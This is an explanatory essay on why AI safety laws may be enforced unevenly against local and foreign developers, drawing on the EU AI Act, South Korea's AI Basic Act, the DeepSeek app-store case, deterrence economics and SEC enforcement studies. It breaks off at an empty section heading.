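# Enforcement asymmetry between local and foreign developers under AI safety law

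## Local, foreign and reachable developers

AI safety laws require companies that build AI systems to assess and reduce the dangers of those systems. Such laws are recent, and most safety measures are still voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions that have begun to make such practices legal requirements. These include the European Union, California and South Korea. Their laws can cover companies anywhere in the world, but the officials who enforce them can normally compel only people and property at home, a problem much older than AI. An enforcement asymmetry exists when this limit leads to a lasting difference in how developers fare after breaking the same rule, depending on where they are based.

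Suppose two companies break the same provision of the EU's AI Act, say by refusing to hand over documents about a model. One is a Brussels start-up whose office, bank account and directors are all in Belgium. The other is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, and its staff and computers are in San Francisco. The Act binds both, and the European Commission supervises the most capable models. If the start-up does not pay its fine, a Belgian court can have the money taken from its account. If the San Francisco company does not pay, the outcome depends on what it owns in Europe and how much it wants to keep selling there. Some people conclude that the start-up will be the one fined because it is the easy case. Others think the Commission will hardly bother with the start-up when a company with billions in revenue has broken the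 same rule.

### What a law covers and what a regulator can compel

The scope of a law is the set of people and companies it binds. The power to enforce it is the ability to compel them, for example by searching an office, collecting a fine or taking a product off the market. Legislators can widen a law's scope by changing its text, but a state normally needs a foreign government's consent to enforce the law in that government's territory.

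*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers abroad whose AI systems produce output that people use in the Union. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include paid access through a programming interface, a chatbot on a website, an app in an app store and the upload of a model to a public repository for download in the Union. Free products also count if they are supplied as part of a commercial activity.

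Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore generally has no authority over a model that a Californian company trains but never offers in Europe, however dangerous the model may be. The guidelines make an exception for models that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union.

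A law can apply even to a local developer before the regulator has the power to enforce it. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to demand evaluations, restrict market access and impose fines only on 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the law bound Mistral in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco equally, but the Commission could not force either to comply.

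The Act includes a requirement meant to make it easier to enforce against foreign companies. Before putting its model on the market, a provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the Union that deals with the regulator on its behalf. This works well with companies that intend to comply, but a company that ignores the rest of the Act can ignore this duty too. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini said in The Next Web's article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. She is plainly right about whom the Act covers. The regulator also has power over a lab with European customers and offices, but that power weakens as the lab has fewer of them.

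### Four kinds of developer

The distinction between local and foreign developers is therefore too coarse to explain who gets punished. Someone trying to collect a fine wants to know where the company has its main establishment, whether it has a subsidiary, staff or assets in the jurisdiction, and whether it offers its product there. These facts divide developers into four kinds.

| Kind of developer | Main establishment in the jurisdiction | Subsidiary, staff or assets there | Offers the product there | Example, seen from the EU |
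|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local developer | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mistral AI |
| Established foreign developer | No | Yes | Yes | Google |
| Remote seller | No | No | Yes | DeepSeek, with its chatbot app |
| Absent developer | No | No | No, but people there use its open-weight model | Tencent, with its Hunyuan models (an imperfect fit) |

Mistral AI trains its own general-purpose models in Paris, and everything a regulator might act against is in the EU. Google is Californian, but its European headquarters in Dublin employs thousands of people, and it earns substantial revenue in every member state. It is used to European sanctions. In July 2026, Brussels fined it $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms, according to The Next Web's article. OpenAI and Anthropic are also established foreign developers with European offices.

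DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a popular chatbot, is a remote seller. Its case arose under data protection law, but it shows the gap between a law's scope and a regulator's power to enforce it better than anything that has happened so far under an AI safety law. DeepSeek had no branch in the European Union, but European law applied because its app was available in German and aimed at users in Germany, as The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* explains. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection authority asked the company either to withdraw the app from German app stores or to put safeguards on the personal data it was sending to China. DeepSeek ignored the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Told DeepSeek App Is Illegal in Germany* (2025). The regulator could not compel DeepSeek, so it turned to two companies it could reach. On 27 June the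 Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content and left them to decide whether to block it in Germany.

A reachable developer is a local or foreign developer with assets, staff, customers or business partners that the regulator can act against. Local developers and established foreign developers are fully reachable. A remote seller is reachable only through others, as DeepSeek was through the app stores. Regulators can easily fine such a company, but the fine is hard to collect, as European authorities learned with the American face-search firm Clearview AI.

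An absent developer has no sales or presence in a jurisdiction, but people there use its model. Open-weight models make this possible because anyone can download the published parameters and run them. Tencent (2025), a Chinese technology conglomerate, released its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 under a licence that opens by stating that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Its video generator carries a similar licence, but the European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* entry lists the weights as available on Hugging Face, a public repository that Europeans use every day. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of image-generation software, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could use the model to make and publish videos. Tencent has other business in Europe, mainly games, so it is absent only with respect to the model.

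The Hunyuan licence's exclusion of the European Union does not fully settle who is responsible for a Hunyuan model there. If the model counts as general-purpose, two rules in the Commission's guidelines could apply, and they give different answers. Under the first, uploading the weights for download in the Union places the model on the market, and the uploader is the provider. Under the second, if a developer first supplies a model outside the Union and has excluded its use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the Union becomes the provider instead. The second rule moves the duty from a developer the Commission may be unable to reach to a company it probably can. It does little about hobbyists who download the weights at home, since the Act exempts purely personal use from the duties it puts on users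 of AI systems.

These labels describe a developer in relation to one jurisdiction and one product. OpenAI is a local developer in California and an established foreign developer in the EU, while Mistral is foreign in California. DeepSeek offers its app to Europeans as a remote seller, but it also publishes weights that other companies run on their own machines. The research group Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through both DeepSeek's own service and Fireworks, an American hosting firm whose customers can use a Chinese model without dealing with its developer.

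### Where frontier developers are based

How much these distinctions matter depends on where developers are based, and they are spread very unevenly across the world. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), attributes 50 of the notable models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. Europe has two, one French and one British, so the EU has only one. Canada and Hong Kong have one each. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. LG AI Research, South Korea's leading developer, made 4.

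These numbers come from a list by Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for setting a new state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation counts. A model belongs to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so some models may count twice. The figures show which countries release many important models, not which country has the most capable one.

In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. They also found that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.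 Chinese developers are still close, however. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* put the best American model 2.7% ahead of its nearest Chinese rival in March 2026.

AI development is also concentrated within the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and together they made 38 of the 95 notable models of 2025. California received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in private investment in American AI that year, according to The Next Web (2026); China's total was $12.4 billion. Most of the leading companies are therefore local to California's regulators, while almost none are local to regulators in Brussels, London or Brasília. If capability is a fair proxy for danger, the riskiest systems are foreign to nearly every regulator outside the United States and China.

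Open-weight models complicate enforcement because people can use them in places where the developer has no presence. The leading ones are mostly Chinese, and they are not far behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and found when a closed model first reached them. A closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, had found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. Both comparisons cover only publicly available models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

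The lag is longer in computer hacking, one of the abilities that worry safety regulators most. Barry compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an earlier version of GLM four to seven months behind, and an earlier group of open-weight models six to ten months behind. A lag of half a year gives little protection. In a test that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page dates to October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six versions. A capability that a Californian company offers only through a paid service in spring may therefore be free to download by autumn, from a developer that European and American regulators can hardly reach.

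### When unequal enforcement counts as asymmetry

Comparing the number of cases against foreign and domestic firms cannot settle whether enforcement is unfair, though complaints usually start there. If the Commission had taken action over ten American models and one French one, it would look like a campaign against Americans, even though the 2025 list holds 50 American models and only one French one. If an authority has no foreign cases, it may be avoiding them, the foreign firms may be complying, or their breaches may be harder to see from abroad.

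A developer that breaks a rule faces an expected sanction of p × L, where p is the probability that a regulator sanctions it and L is the loss the sanction causes it. Enforcement asymmetry exists when developers that broke the same rule to a similar degree face a lasting difference in p or L because of where they are based. L is the loss the developer actually suffers, so if nobody can collect a €20 million fine, L may be little more than the harm from bad publicity.

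A regulator can sanction local offenders more often but foreign offenders more heavily. If it sanctions half of all local offenders, costing each 1% of its turnover, and a tenth of foreign offenders, costing each 5%, the expected sanction is 0.5% of turnover in both groups. A study of only how often firms are sanctioned would find a bias against local firms, while a study of only the size of sanctions would find a bias against foreign firms.

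Differences in developers' size and in the rules that apply to them can both be mistaken for enforcement asymmetry. Nearly all the frontier developers that a European regulator deals with are both large and foreign, and there are so few large European developers to compare them with that it is hard to tell whether size or nationality drew the regulator's attention. The rules also differ between models, because the AI Act puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch's estimates, which are rough for the American models, put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. If it does not designate Kimi K2.5, and then brings more cases under those duties against OpenAI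 than against Moonshot, the threshold explains the difference and enforcement may have been even.

Disagreement about enforcement asymmetry comes down to three questions.

1. Whom do regulators pursue? An office with a small staff has reason to choose cases it can finish, which favours action against local developers. It also has reason to choose the cases with the most harm and the most money in them, which in AI usually means foreign ones.
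2. Do the sanctions bite? The effective penalty is the most that a sanction can really cost a developer, and it is limited by what the developer owns within reach and by what access to the market is worth to it. For Google in Europe that is an enormous sum. For a company that publishes weights from abroad and sells nothing in Europe it may be close to zero.
3. What follows for safety? A frontier developer trains its models in its home state, the country or state where it is based, and a regulator elsewhere usually meets the model only on release. Even perfectly equal fines might change what the company sells abroad and leave the way it trains and tests at home as it was.

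## The case that regulators pursue the firms they can reach

The claim that regulators pursue the firms they can reach needs only two assumptions, that companies weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the expected losses and that regulators have fewer staff than cases. It does not require favouritism or hostility towards any country. Gary Becker and George Stigler of the University of Chicago and Steven Shavell of Harvard worked out most of the argument between 1968 and 1986, using examples such as burglary, mislabelled textiles and nuclear power stations. If the argument carries over to AI, developers with no local presence have less reason than local ones to obey safety laws, and regulators have less reason to pursue them, even when the absent developers' models are far more dangerous.

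### Why a distant developer has less to fear

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which first appeared in 1968, treated offenders of every kind, from murderers to tax evaders, as people making an ordinary economic choice. Someone commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with the same time and money. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

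EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the offender's utility function, which captures how they feel about risk. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf. A company that breaks an AI safety rule gains G, which is mostly the cost of compliance it avoids and the revenue from releasing a model sooner. It comes out ahead if

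G > p × L

where p × L is the expected sanction.

Suppose a local developer and a foreign one could each save €2 million by skipping tests that a law requires, and the fine for skipping them is €5 million. If the regulator fines half of all local offenders, the local developer expects to lose €2.5 million and runs the tests. If it fines only one foreign offender in twenty, the foreign developer expects to lose €250,000 and skips them.

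A higher fine could make up for a low chance of punishment. Becker pointed out that catching and convicting people takes police, judges and juries, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing to impose. If offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best with a very low p and a correspondingly high fine. In the example, a fine above €40 million would deter the absent developer at the same one-in-twenty chance. But Becker also noted that offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and American data on seven felonies suggested that felons were like this. If AI companies are too, heavy fines that regulators rarely impose will deter them less than the formula implies.

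A more serious obstacle is that a fine can exceed what the offender has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause accidents costing more than they own. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. Let x be the cost of taking care, a(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises x + a(x) × h. When y is less than h, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and must pay for any accident minimises x + a(x) × y instead, and so takes too little care. If y is low enough, the injurer takes no care at all.

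A $5,000 precaution that cuts the risk of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 4% is worth buying because it prevents $6,000 of expected harm. But an owner with $30,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves them only 6% of $30,000, or $1,800, and they don't buy it.

An absent developer may be one of the richest companies in its home state, but the effective penalty is small because the regulator can reach little of that wealth. If the absent developer in the earlier example has only €1 million at stake in the regulator's jurisdiction, it will skip the €2 million tests even when a sanction is certain, and raising the official fine to €40 million or €400 million will not change its decision. Becker's remedy of raising the fine can therefore offset a low p, but not a low L.

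Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who cannot pay from offenders who are not caught, two problems that economists had tended to conflate. An absent developer is easy to identify and has plenty of money, so it fits neither description exactly. But it affects the regulator's calculation as both kinds of offender would, because a sanction is unlikely and the developer would lose little if one came.

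One of Shavell's results weakens the argument. He compared strict liability, under which an injurer pays for every accident it causes, with a negligence rule, under which an injurer that has taken proper care pays nothing. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care. An owner with $60,000 would not buy the precaution under strict liability, because it reduces the owner's expected loss by only $3,600. Under negligence, the owner would buy it, because it removes the whole 10% risk of losing $60,000, an expected loss of $6,000. AI safety laws mostly resemble the negligence rule, because a developer that does the required tests and paperwork owes no fine. A foreign developer with a modest stake in a market may therefore comply fully, provided the law makes clear what compliance is and the regulator has a fair chance of noticing a breach.

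### How a regulator with few staff chooses its cases

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, argued that an agency's budget limits how much it can enforce. With enough police, he wrote, a state could identify almost every speeding car, but no society will pay for that, so legislators fund much less enforcement. He suspected that small budgets are sometimes deliberate, because underfunding a law is easier than repealing it. A parliament can pass an AI law that applies worldwide and then give the regulator only enough money to handle domestic cases.

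Stigler also thought that agencies spend their limited budgets badly. They use annual reports to justify last year's spending and ask for more, and the easiest way to do that is to list what they have done. The Federal Trade Commission could report that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants to check fur and textile labels and had settled 213 cases, but it had no way of knowing whether this was too much enforcement or too little. Agencies judged like this tend to "seek numerous, easy cases to dress up" their records. Stigler wanted them to minimise the sum of the damage from offences and the cost of enforcement, which would lead them to pursue frequent offenders and those who do the most damage.

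The argument is most convincing if the regulator already behaves as Stigler wished and cares only about harm. Let a case cost c staff-months, succeed with probability s, and prevent h units of harm if it succeeds. With a fixed staff, the regulator prevents the most harm by taking cases in order of

(s × h) / c

which is the harm it can expect to prevent per staff-month. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real regulator.

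| | Local case | Case against an absent foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in staff-months (c) | 5 | 40 |
| Chance of success (s) | 80% | 10% |
| Harm prevented if it succeeds (h) | 1 unit | 50 units |
| Expected harm prevented per staff-month | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Expected successful cases per staff-month | 0.16 | 0.0025 |

A case against a foreign developer costs more because officials have to translate documents, ask other governments for help and argue about jurisdiction. Stigler noted that businesses can also raise a regulator's costs on purpose. The chance of success is low because the company may ignore the decision and courts in its home state may refuse to enforce a foreign fine.

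In this example the foreign developer's conduct is 50 times as harmful, but a regulator that cares only about harm still takes the local case. It would take the foreign case instead if the chance of success abroad rose above 12.8%, since 0.128 × 50 / 40 = 0.16. It would also switch if the foreign case took less than about 31 staff-months or prevented more than 64 units of harm. None of these changes is large, so the choice is close for such a regulator.

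A regulator judged by the number of cases it wins never takes the foreign case, however dangerous the developer is, because the local case yields 64 times as many wins per staff-month. Even if the foreign case were certain to succeed, it would yield 0.025 wins per staff-month, less than a sixth of the local figure.

The model treats each case as separate, although one win against a foreign developer might frighten others into complying. A regulator that counted this effect would put h higher, perhaps well above 64. It might also notice that, by Becker's formula, absent developers who never face a case have an incentive to break more rules, which increases the harm it is ignoring.

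The supply of local offenders matters too. If an office has 400 staff-months a year and each local case takes five, it needs 80 local offenders to fill its time. If there are only 20, it has 300 staff-months left for foreign developers. A law that covers every business offering an AI product gives a regulator hundreds of possible local cases, but one that covers only frontier developers gives most regulators very few, because most jurisdictions have one frontier developer or none. The argument is therefore much stronger for broad AI laws than for rules on the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

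The model predicts that regulators will favour developers they can reach, who are not always local. If a foreign developer has an office and customers in the jurisdiction and the chance of success is 50%, the same 40-month case prevents 0.625 units of harm per staff-month, nearly four times as much as the local case.

### Complaints, evidence and early wins

Regulators also lean towards cases close to home because they depend on other people to tell them about breaches. South Korea's science ministry, for instance, may investigate a possible violation of the country's AI law when it discovers one itself or receives a report or complaint, according to a guide by the legal publisher Chambers. Complaints come mainly from local users, so a regulator hears little about harm to people elsewhere. These complaints don't necessarily single out local companies, because people in Seoul can complain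 about ChatGPT as easily as about a Korean chatbot. Tips from employees favour local cases more clearly, because someone who works in the regulator's city is more likely to know that the regulator exists and can speak to an official without crossing a border.

Evidence is also easier to collect from local firms. Officials can search a local office and question its staff, but for an absent developer they may have only what the company chooses to send. Better technology does not remove this difficulty. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI models in use. Large providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them, but Ansari judged that this readiness holds only if the company operating the model cooperates. The paper did not study which companies regulators pursue, but if the tools need a cooperative company, they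 will work best on companies that a regulator can compel to cooperate.

A new agency has a further reason to begin with safe cases, because it must soon persuade legislators to renew its budget. If the office with 400 staff-months spends them all on foreign cases like those in the table, it can bring ten, with a 35% chance of losing them all. If it spends them on local cases, it can bring 80 and expect to win 64. The foreign cases prevent only slightly less harm on average (50 units against 64), but the local cases are much easier to explain to a parliamentary committee.

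An agency that starts with local firms can also get better at pursuing them, which makes foreign cases look worse each year by comparison. Garoupa and Jellal (2003) added learning to the standard model of law enforcement, so that an agency's costs fall as it gains experience of detecting and convicting offenders. If practice cuts the time a local case takes from 5 staff-months to 4, the foreign case is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 16%, up from 12.8%.

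Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, complicates this account of what officials want. Holzman, Marshall and Schmidt (2024), in *When are firms on the hot seat?*, built a database of the SEC's formal investigations, including those that ended without charges. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Who Gets Investigated?* (2026), in which Marshall explains the research, reports that regional offices open fewer investigations when they are busy, which is consistent with a staff shortage. But SEC lawyers' careers depended more on opening investigations than on how the cases ended, so losing a hard case may harm an official's career less than the argument about early wins assumes.

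Attention from the press, analysts and litigators also made an SEC investigation more likely, though these investigations were less likely to end in charges. The most famous AI developers are foreign to nearly every regulator. If AI regulators behave like the SEC, they may open many investigations of well-known foreign companies but bring charges in few of them. Counting investigations would then make regulators look much tougher on foreign companies than counting sanctions would.

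### A test with American companies

The best direct evidence that distance matters also comes from the SEC. In *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) asked whether companies far from SEC offices broke accounting rules more often, and whether the SEC was less likely to pursue them. They tested two explanations. Companies near an office might know more about what the SEC was looking for, through lawyers, former officials and cases against their neighbours. The SEC might also prefer nearby cases because they are cheaper, and companies might know this. Officials had told government auditors that travel outside their own region was a significant cost.

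Kedia and Rajgopal used restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, as a sign of misconduct. They compared 331 American companies that lowered their reported income in this way between January 1997 and June 2002 with about 11,400 that did not restate. For each of the 985 counties with at least one company headquarters, they subtracted the county's share of all public companies from its share of restating ones. A county with 10% of all companies and 12% of the restating ones would score 2 percentage points. They then compared these scores with the county's distance from the SEC's headquarters or the nearest of its five regional offices, controlling for county size and growth, the quality of state courts and other differences.

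Misreporting was lower near SEC offices. Of the counties with the lowest misreporting scores, 49% were within 100 km of an office, against 27% of those with the highest. Kedia and Rajgopal estimated that being within 100 km was associated with about 0.1 fewer restating companies in a county, and they put the effect at 3.5 times. That figure looks too high because they divided 0.1 by 0.028, the share of all companies that restated, instead of by the average number of restating companies per county, which is about 0.34 (331 divided by 985). Using the county average, nearby counties had roughly 30% fewer restating companies than average, which is still a substantial difference.

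Several checks support the result. Distance had no significant effect on restatements that raised income, which are less likely to involve fraud. It still mattered among the 107 restatements that another research team classified as deliberate irregularities. Differences in detection are unlikely to explain the pattern, because more thorough policing near the offices would, if anything, have uncovered more false accounts there.

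Past enforcement also mattered, but only in the 2% of counties with more than two earlier SEC actions. Companies there misreported less, while companies in counties with one or two actions misreported as much as those in counties with none. Kedia and Rajgopal could not tell whether companies had learned from their neighbours' punishment or the SEC had already caught the local offenders.

The evidence on what the SEC itself did is weaker. It was more likely to act against companies near its offices, but among counties with restatements, being nearby raised the likelihood of enforcement by only 3.8% relative to the average, or about a fifth of a percentage point. Press coverage seems to have mattered more. Adding the number of news reports to the statistical model raised its pseudo-R², a measure of how much variation it explained, from 20% to 33%. Distance inside the United States therefore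 made a small difference to the probability of punishment and apparently a larger one to companies' behaviour.

Kedia and Rajgopal studied only companies headquartered in the United States, because they lacked data on those based abroad. The SEC has the same legal powers over every company in their sample, so their results measure the effects of travel, information and staff time within one country. Regulators pursuing foreign companies also face refusals to hand over documents and trouble collecting fines. The gap in enforcement should therefore be wider between countries than between counties, but Kedia and Rajgopal could not measure how much wider.

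Later work used changes in the SEC's offices to better isolate the effect of distance. Nguyen and Nguyen (2017), in *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance*, collected the SEC's public announcements of insider-trading cases. They found that the agency was more likely to investigate companies near its offices and that illegal insider trading increased with distance from them. When the SEC closed an office, insider trading at nearby companies rose compared with similar companies elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with distance alone, because the companies' distance from the SEC changed without the companies moving.

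In 2007 the SEC upgraded its six district offices to regional offices and gave them more budget and staff. Weber, Xu and Zhang report in *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that these offices then opened more cases and that companies in their areas manipulated their earnings less. These companies also became more cautious, and their spending on research and development fell by 6%, according to Gies College of Business (2026), where Zhang teaches. If local AI developers respond similarly, uneven enforcement would make them safer but also slow them down, while their competitors abroad carried on as before.

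### The complaint of reverse discrimination in South Korea

In AI policy, the companies that expect to be disadvantaged make this argument most forcefully. Korean industry calls the problem reverse discrimination, meaning that a country's rules end up treating its own companies worse than foreign ones. After the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, critics said that global technology companies had long been good at avoiding Korean law on online platforms, so the new rules might in practice bind only domestic companies, according to Metro Seoul's *Starting the Preparation of Subordinate Regulations Amid Equity Controversy*. After the Act took effect in January 2026, industry still objected that it covers every local company but only those foreign companies above certain thresholds, Mulrenan (2026) reported in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*.

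In this form, the complaint confuses the Act's scope with the power to enforce it. The Act extends to activities abroad that affect Korean users or the Korean market. The thresholds, which the US International Trade Administration lists as amounts of revenue or numbers of Korean users, decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. A small foreign app maker can therefore be bound by the Act but have no representative in Korea. KoreaTechDesk, a news site for start-ups, made this narrower complaint when the Act came into force, warning that overseas providers below the thresholds remained out of reach. This is the version that deterrence theory supports, and it concerns smaller companies. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025, before the Act came into force, that the ministry's plans would cover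 the largest foreign developers.

Some Korean numbers fit the model quite well. In a Startup Alliance survey cited by KoreaTechDesk, only 2% of Korean AI start-ups had prepared a formal compliance framework before the Act took effect, so the ministry could find many easy cases if it wanted them. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has suspended fines for at least the first year. The burden on local companies so far is therefore mainly the work of complying, or worry about it. That burden is still unequal if small foreign competitors feel free to ignore the Act.

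American companies have made the opposite complaint about the same law. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends that the government remove the revenue and user thresholds because they trigger stricter oversight of foreign firms. It argues that oversight should depend on whether a system is high-impact, regardless of where the provider is based. Both complaints can be justified, because the law requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, a duty no Korean company has, but exempts small foreign companies.

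### Evidence that would count against the argument

Korea also supplies some evidence against the view that regulators mostly punish domestic firms. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) compiles the financial penalties that the country's competition authority imposed from 2016 to 2025. The average for American companies was 21 times the average for Korean ones. Without abuse-of-dominance cases, which made up 87% of the American total, it was still three times as high. This research also comes from ITIF, which wants Washington to demand better treatment for American firms, and an average penalty depends heavily on the size of the companies and what they did. Nor does the comparison show how many offenders in each group escaped punishment. Even so, the penalties are hard to reconcile with the claim that foreign companies are treated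 leniently. They fit better with the claim that regulators pursue the firms they can reach, if the American companies that paid had business in Korea that they wanted to keep.

The argument that regulators pursue the firms they can reach is hard to test, because whenever a regulator fines a foreign company, someone can say that the company must have been reachable. To test it, researchers would need to decide in advance which developers are out of reach, using facts such as offices, assets and sales, and then compare them with local developers that broke the same rule. The argument would be weakened if regulators sanctioned remote sellers and absent developers about as often as local ones and imposed similar losses on them, or if regulators with many unpunished local offenders still spent most of their staff time on distant companies.

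The theory would also be in doubt if distant developers complied just as well without enforcement, since it predicts more breaches where the expected sanction is lower. The SEC studies found that pattern for accounting and insider trading. Testing it for AI safety rules would require measuring breaches without relying on regulators' own cases, and an absent developer's safety testing is much harder to check from outside than a company's published accounts.

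The Berlin regulator's action against DeepSeek is weak evidence against this view, since the regulator had plenty of German companies to supervise. But going through Apple and Google probably took far less work than trying to collect a fine in China would have. In the worked example, such a shortcut would only have to bring the foreign case below 31 staff-months, or raise its chance of success above 12.8%, for the regulator to choose it.

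## The case that foreign developers face as much enforcement or more

A regulator that wants its decisions obeyed has good reason to pursue a company like Google, which has European offices, millions of customers and a reputation to protect. A two-person local start-up may have no money to pay a fine. By this reasoning, regulators have more leverage over large foreign developers than over small local ones, so foreign developers should face at least as much enforcement. The US government and some critics in Washington also expect regulators to treat foreign companies more harshly, but they blame bias, since foreign companies have no votes and punishing them helps their local competitors.

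The two arguments lead to different predictions about a foreign company that does little business in the country. A regulator that focuses on the companies it has the most leverage over will leave such a company alone, while a regulator biased against foreign companies will treat it worse than a local company of the same size.

### The Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made the best-known version of the leverage argument in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Bradford argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to set standards for companies worldwide on its own, in fields from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment. Few global companies can do without the European market, and they must follow European rules to sell there. In an interview about the theory, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford said that the EU does not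 need to coerce anyone because "market forces alone are sufficient".

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large and fairly uniform consumer market, institutions capable of regulating it and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to accept the local rules, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere when financial rules become a burden. Companies must also find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to treat each market differently. Sometimes the law forces this, since two global companies cannot merge in some countries and stay separate in others, but more often it is cheaper to make one product.

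Only the last condition concerns what a company does outside Europe. The other four should be enough to make it comply within Europe, which is what matters for enforcement. If Bradford is right, the number of fines is a poor measure of a regulator's power, because a developer with a lot to lose will usually comply before anyone opens a case.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They split a company's response into two decisions, the first of which is whether to stay in the European market. The larger that market is, the more profit the company gives up by leaving. Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion the world spent on AI in 2021, or 20%, but that figure includes non-EU countries such as Norway and Switzerland. The Commission had estimated 22% by assuming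 that the EU's share of AI matched its share of software. Siegmann and Anderljung treated the EU's 15% share of world GDP as the minimum for its share of AI spending.

A company that stays must then decide whether to sell the European version in other countries too. It will do so if the lost revenue and extra compliance costs outside Europe are less than the cost of keeping two versions. For example, if selling only the EU-compliant model would cost a developer €100 million a year in lost customers outside Europe and €50 million in extra testing, but maintaining a separate model for the rest of the world would cost €300 million a year, the developer will sell the compliant one everywhere.

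Keeping two versions of a product costs more the earlier in development they have to diverge. A company can easily add a notice telling European users that they are talking to a machine, but a rule about training data might force it to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung thought some rules for general-purpose models would change products worldwide if the final Act covered such models, which it does.

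Siegmann and Anderljung's evidence comes mostly from older laws. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, 58% of popular websites also offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. European rules on chemicals changed products worldwide, but rules on metals did not, because chemical companies sell globally while the metals industry is mostly regional. Leverage makes enforcement easier, but they warned that the effect still depends on competent enforcement, since without it companies could ignore EU rules even inside the EU.

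The theory fits Chinese developers less well. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected little effect on China because its dominant technology companies mostly stayed at home and those that went abroad tended to have separate products for foreign markets. Europeans now use many Chinese models, but often as open weights they download and run without buying anything from the developer. Bradford's fourth condition assumes that a company has to enter a market to reach its consumers, but a developer that publishes weights can reach them without doing so.

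A smaller market also gives a government less leverage over foreign developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, warn that if Britain imposed requirements that companies do not already meet, some might leave rather than comply. They consider a Brussels Effect more likely than a London one, and they advise Britain to build on what companies have already promised. The same caution should apply to South Korea. Even the EU cannot assume that developers will want its market, since Tencent's licence for its image generator excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea.

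### The effective penalty in three cases

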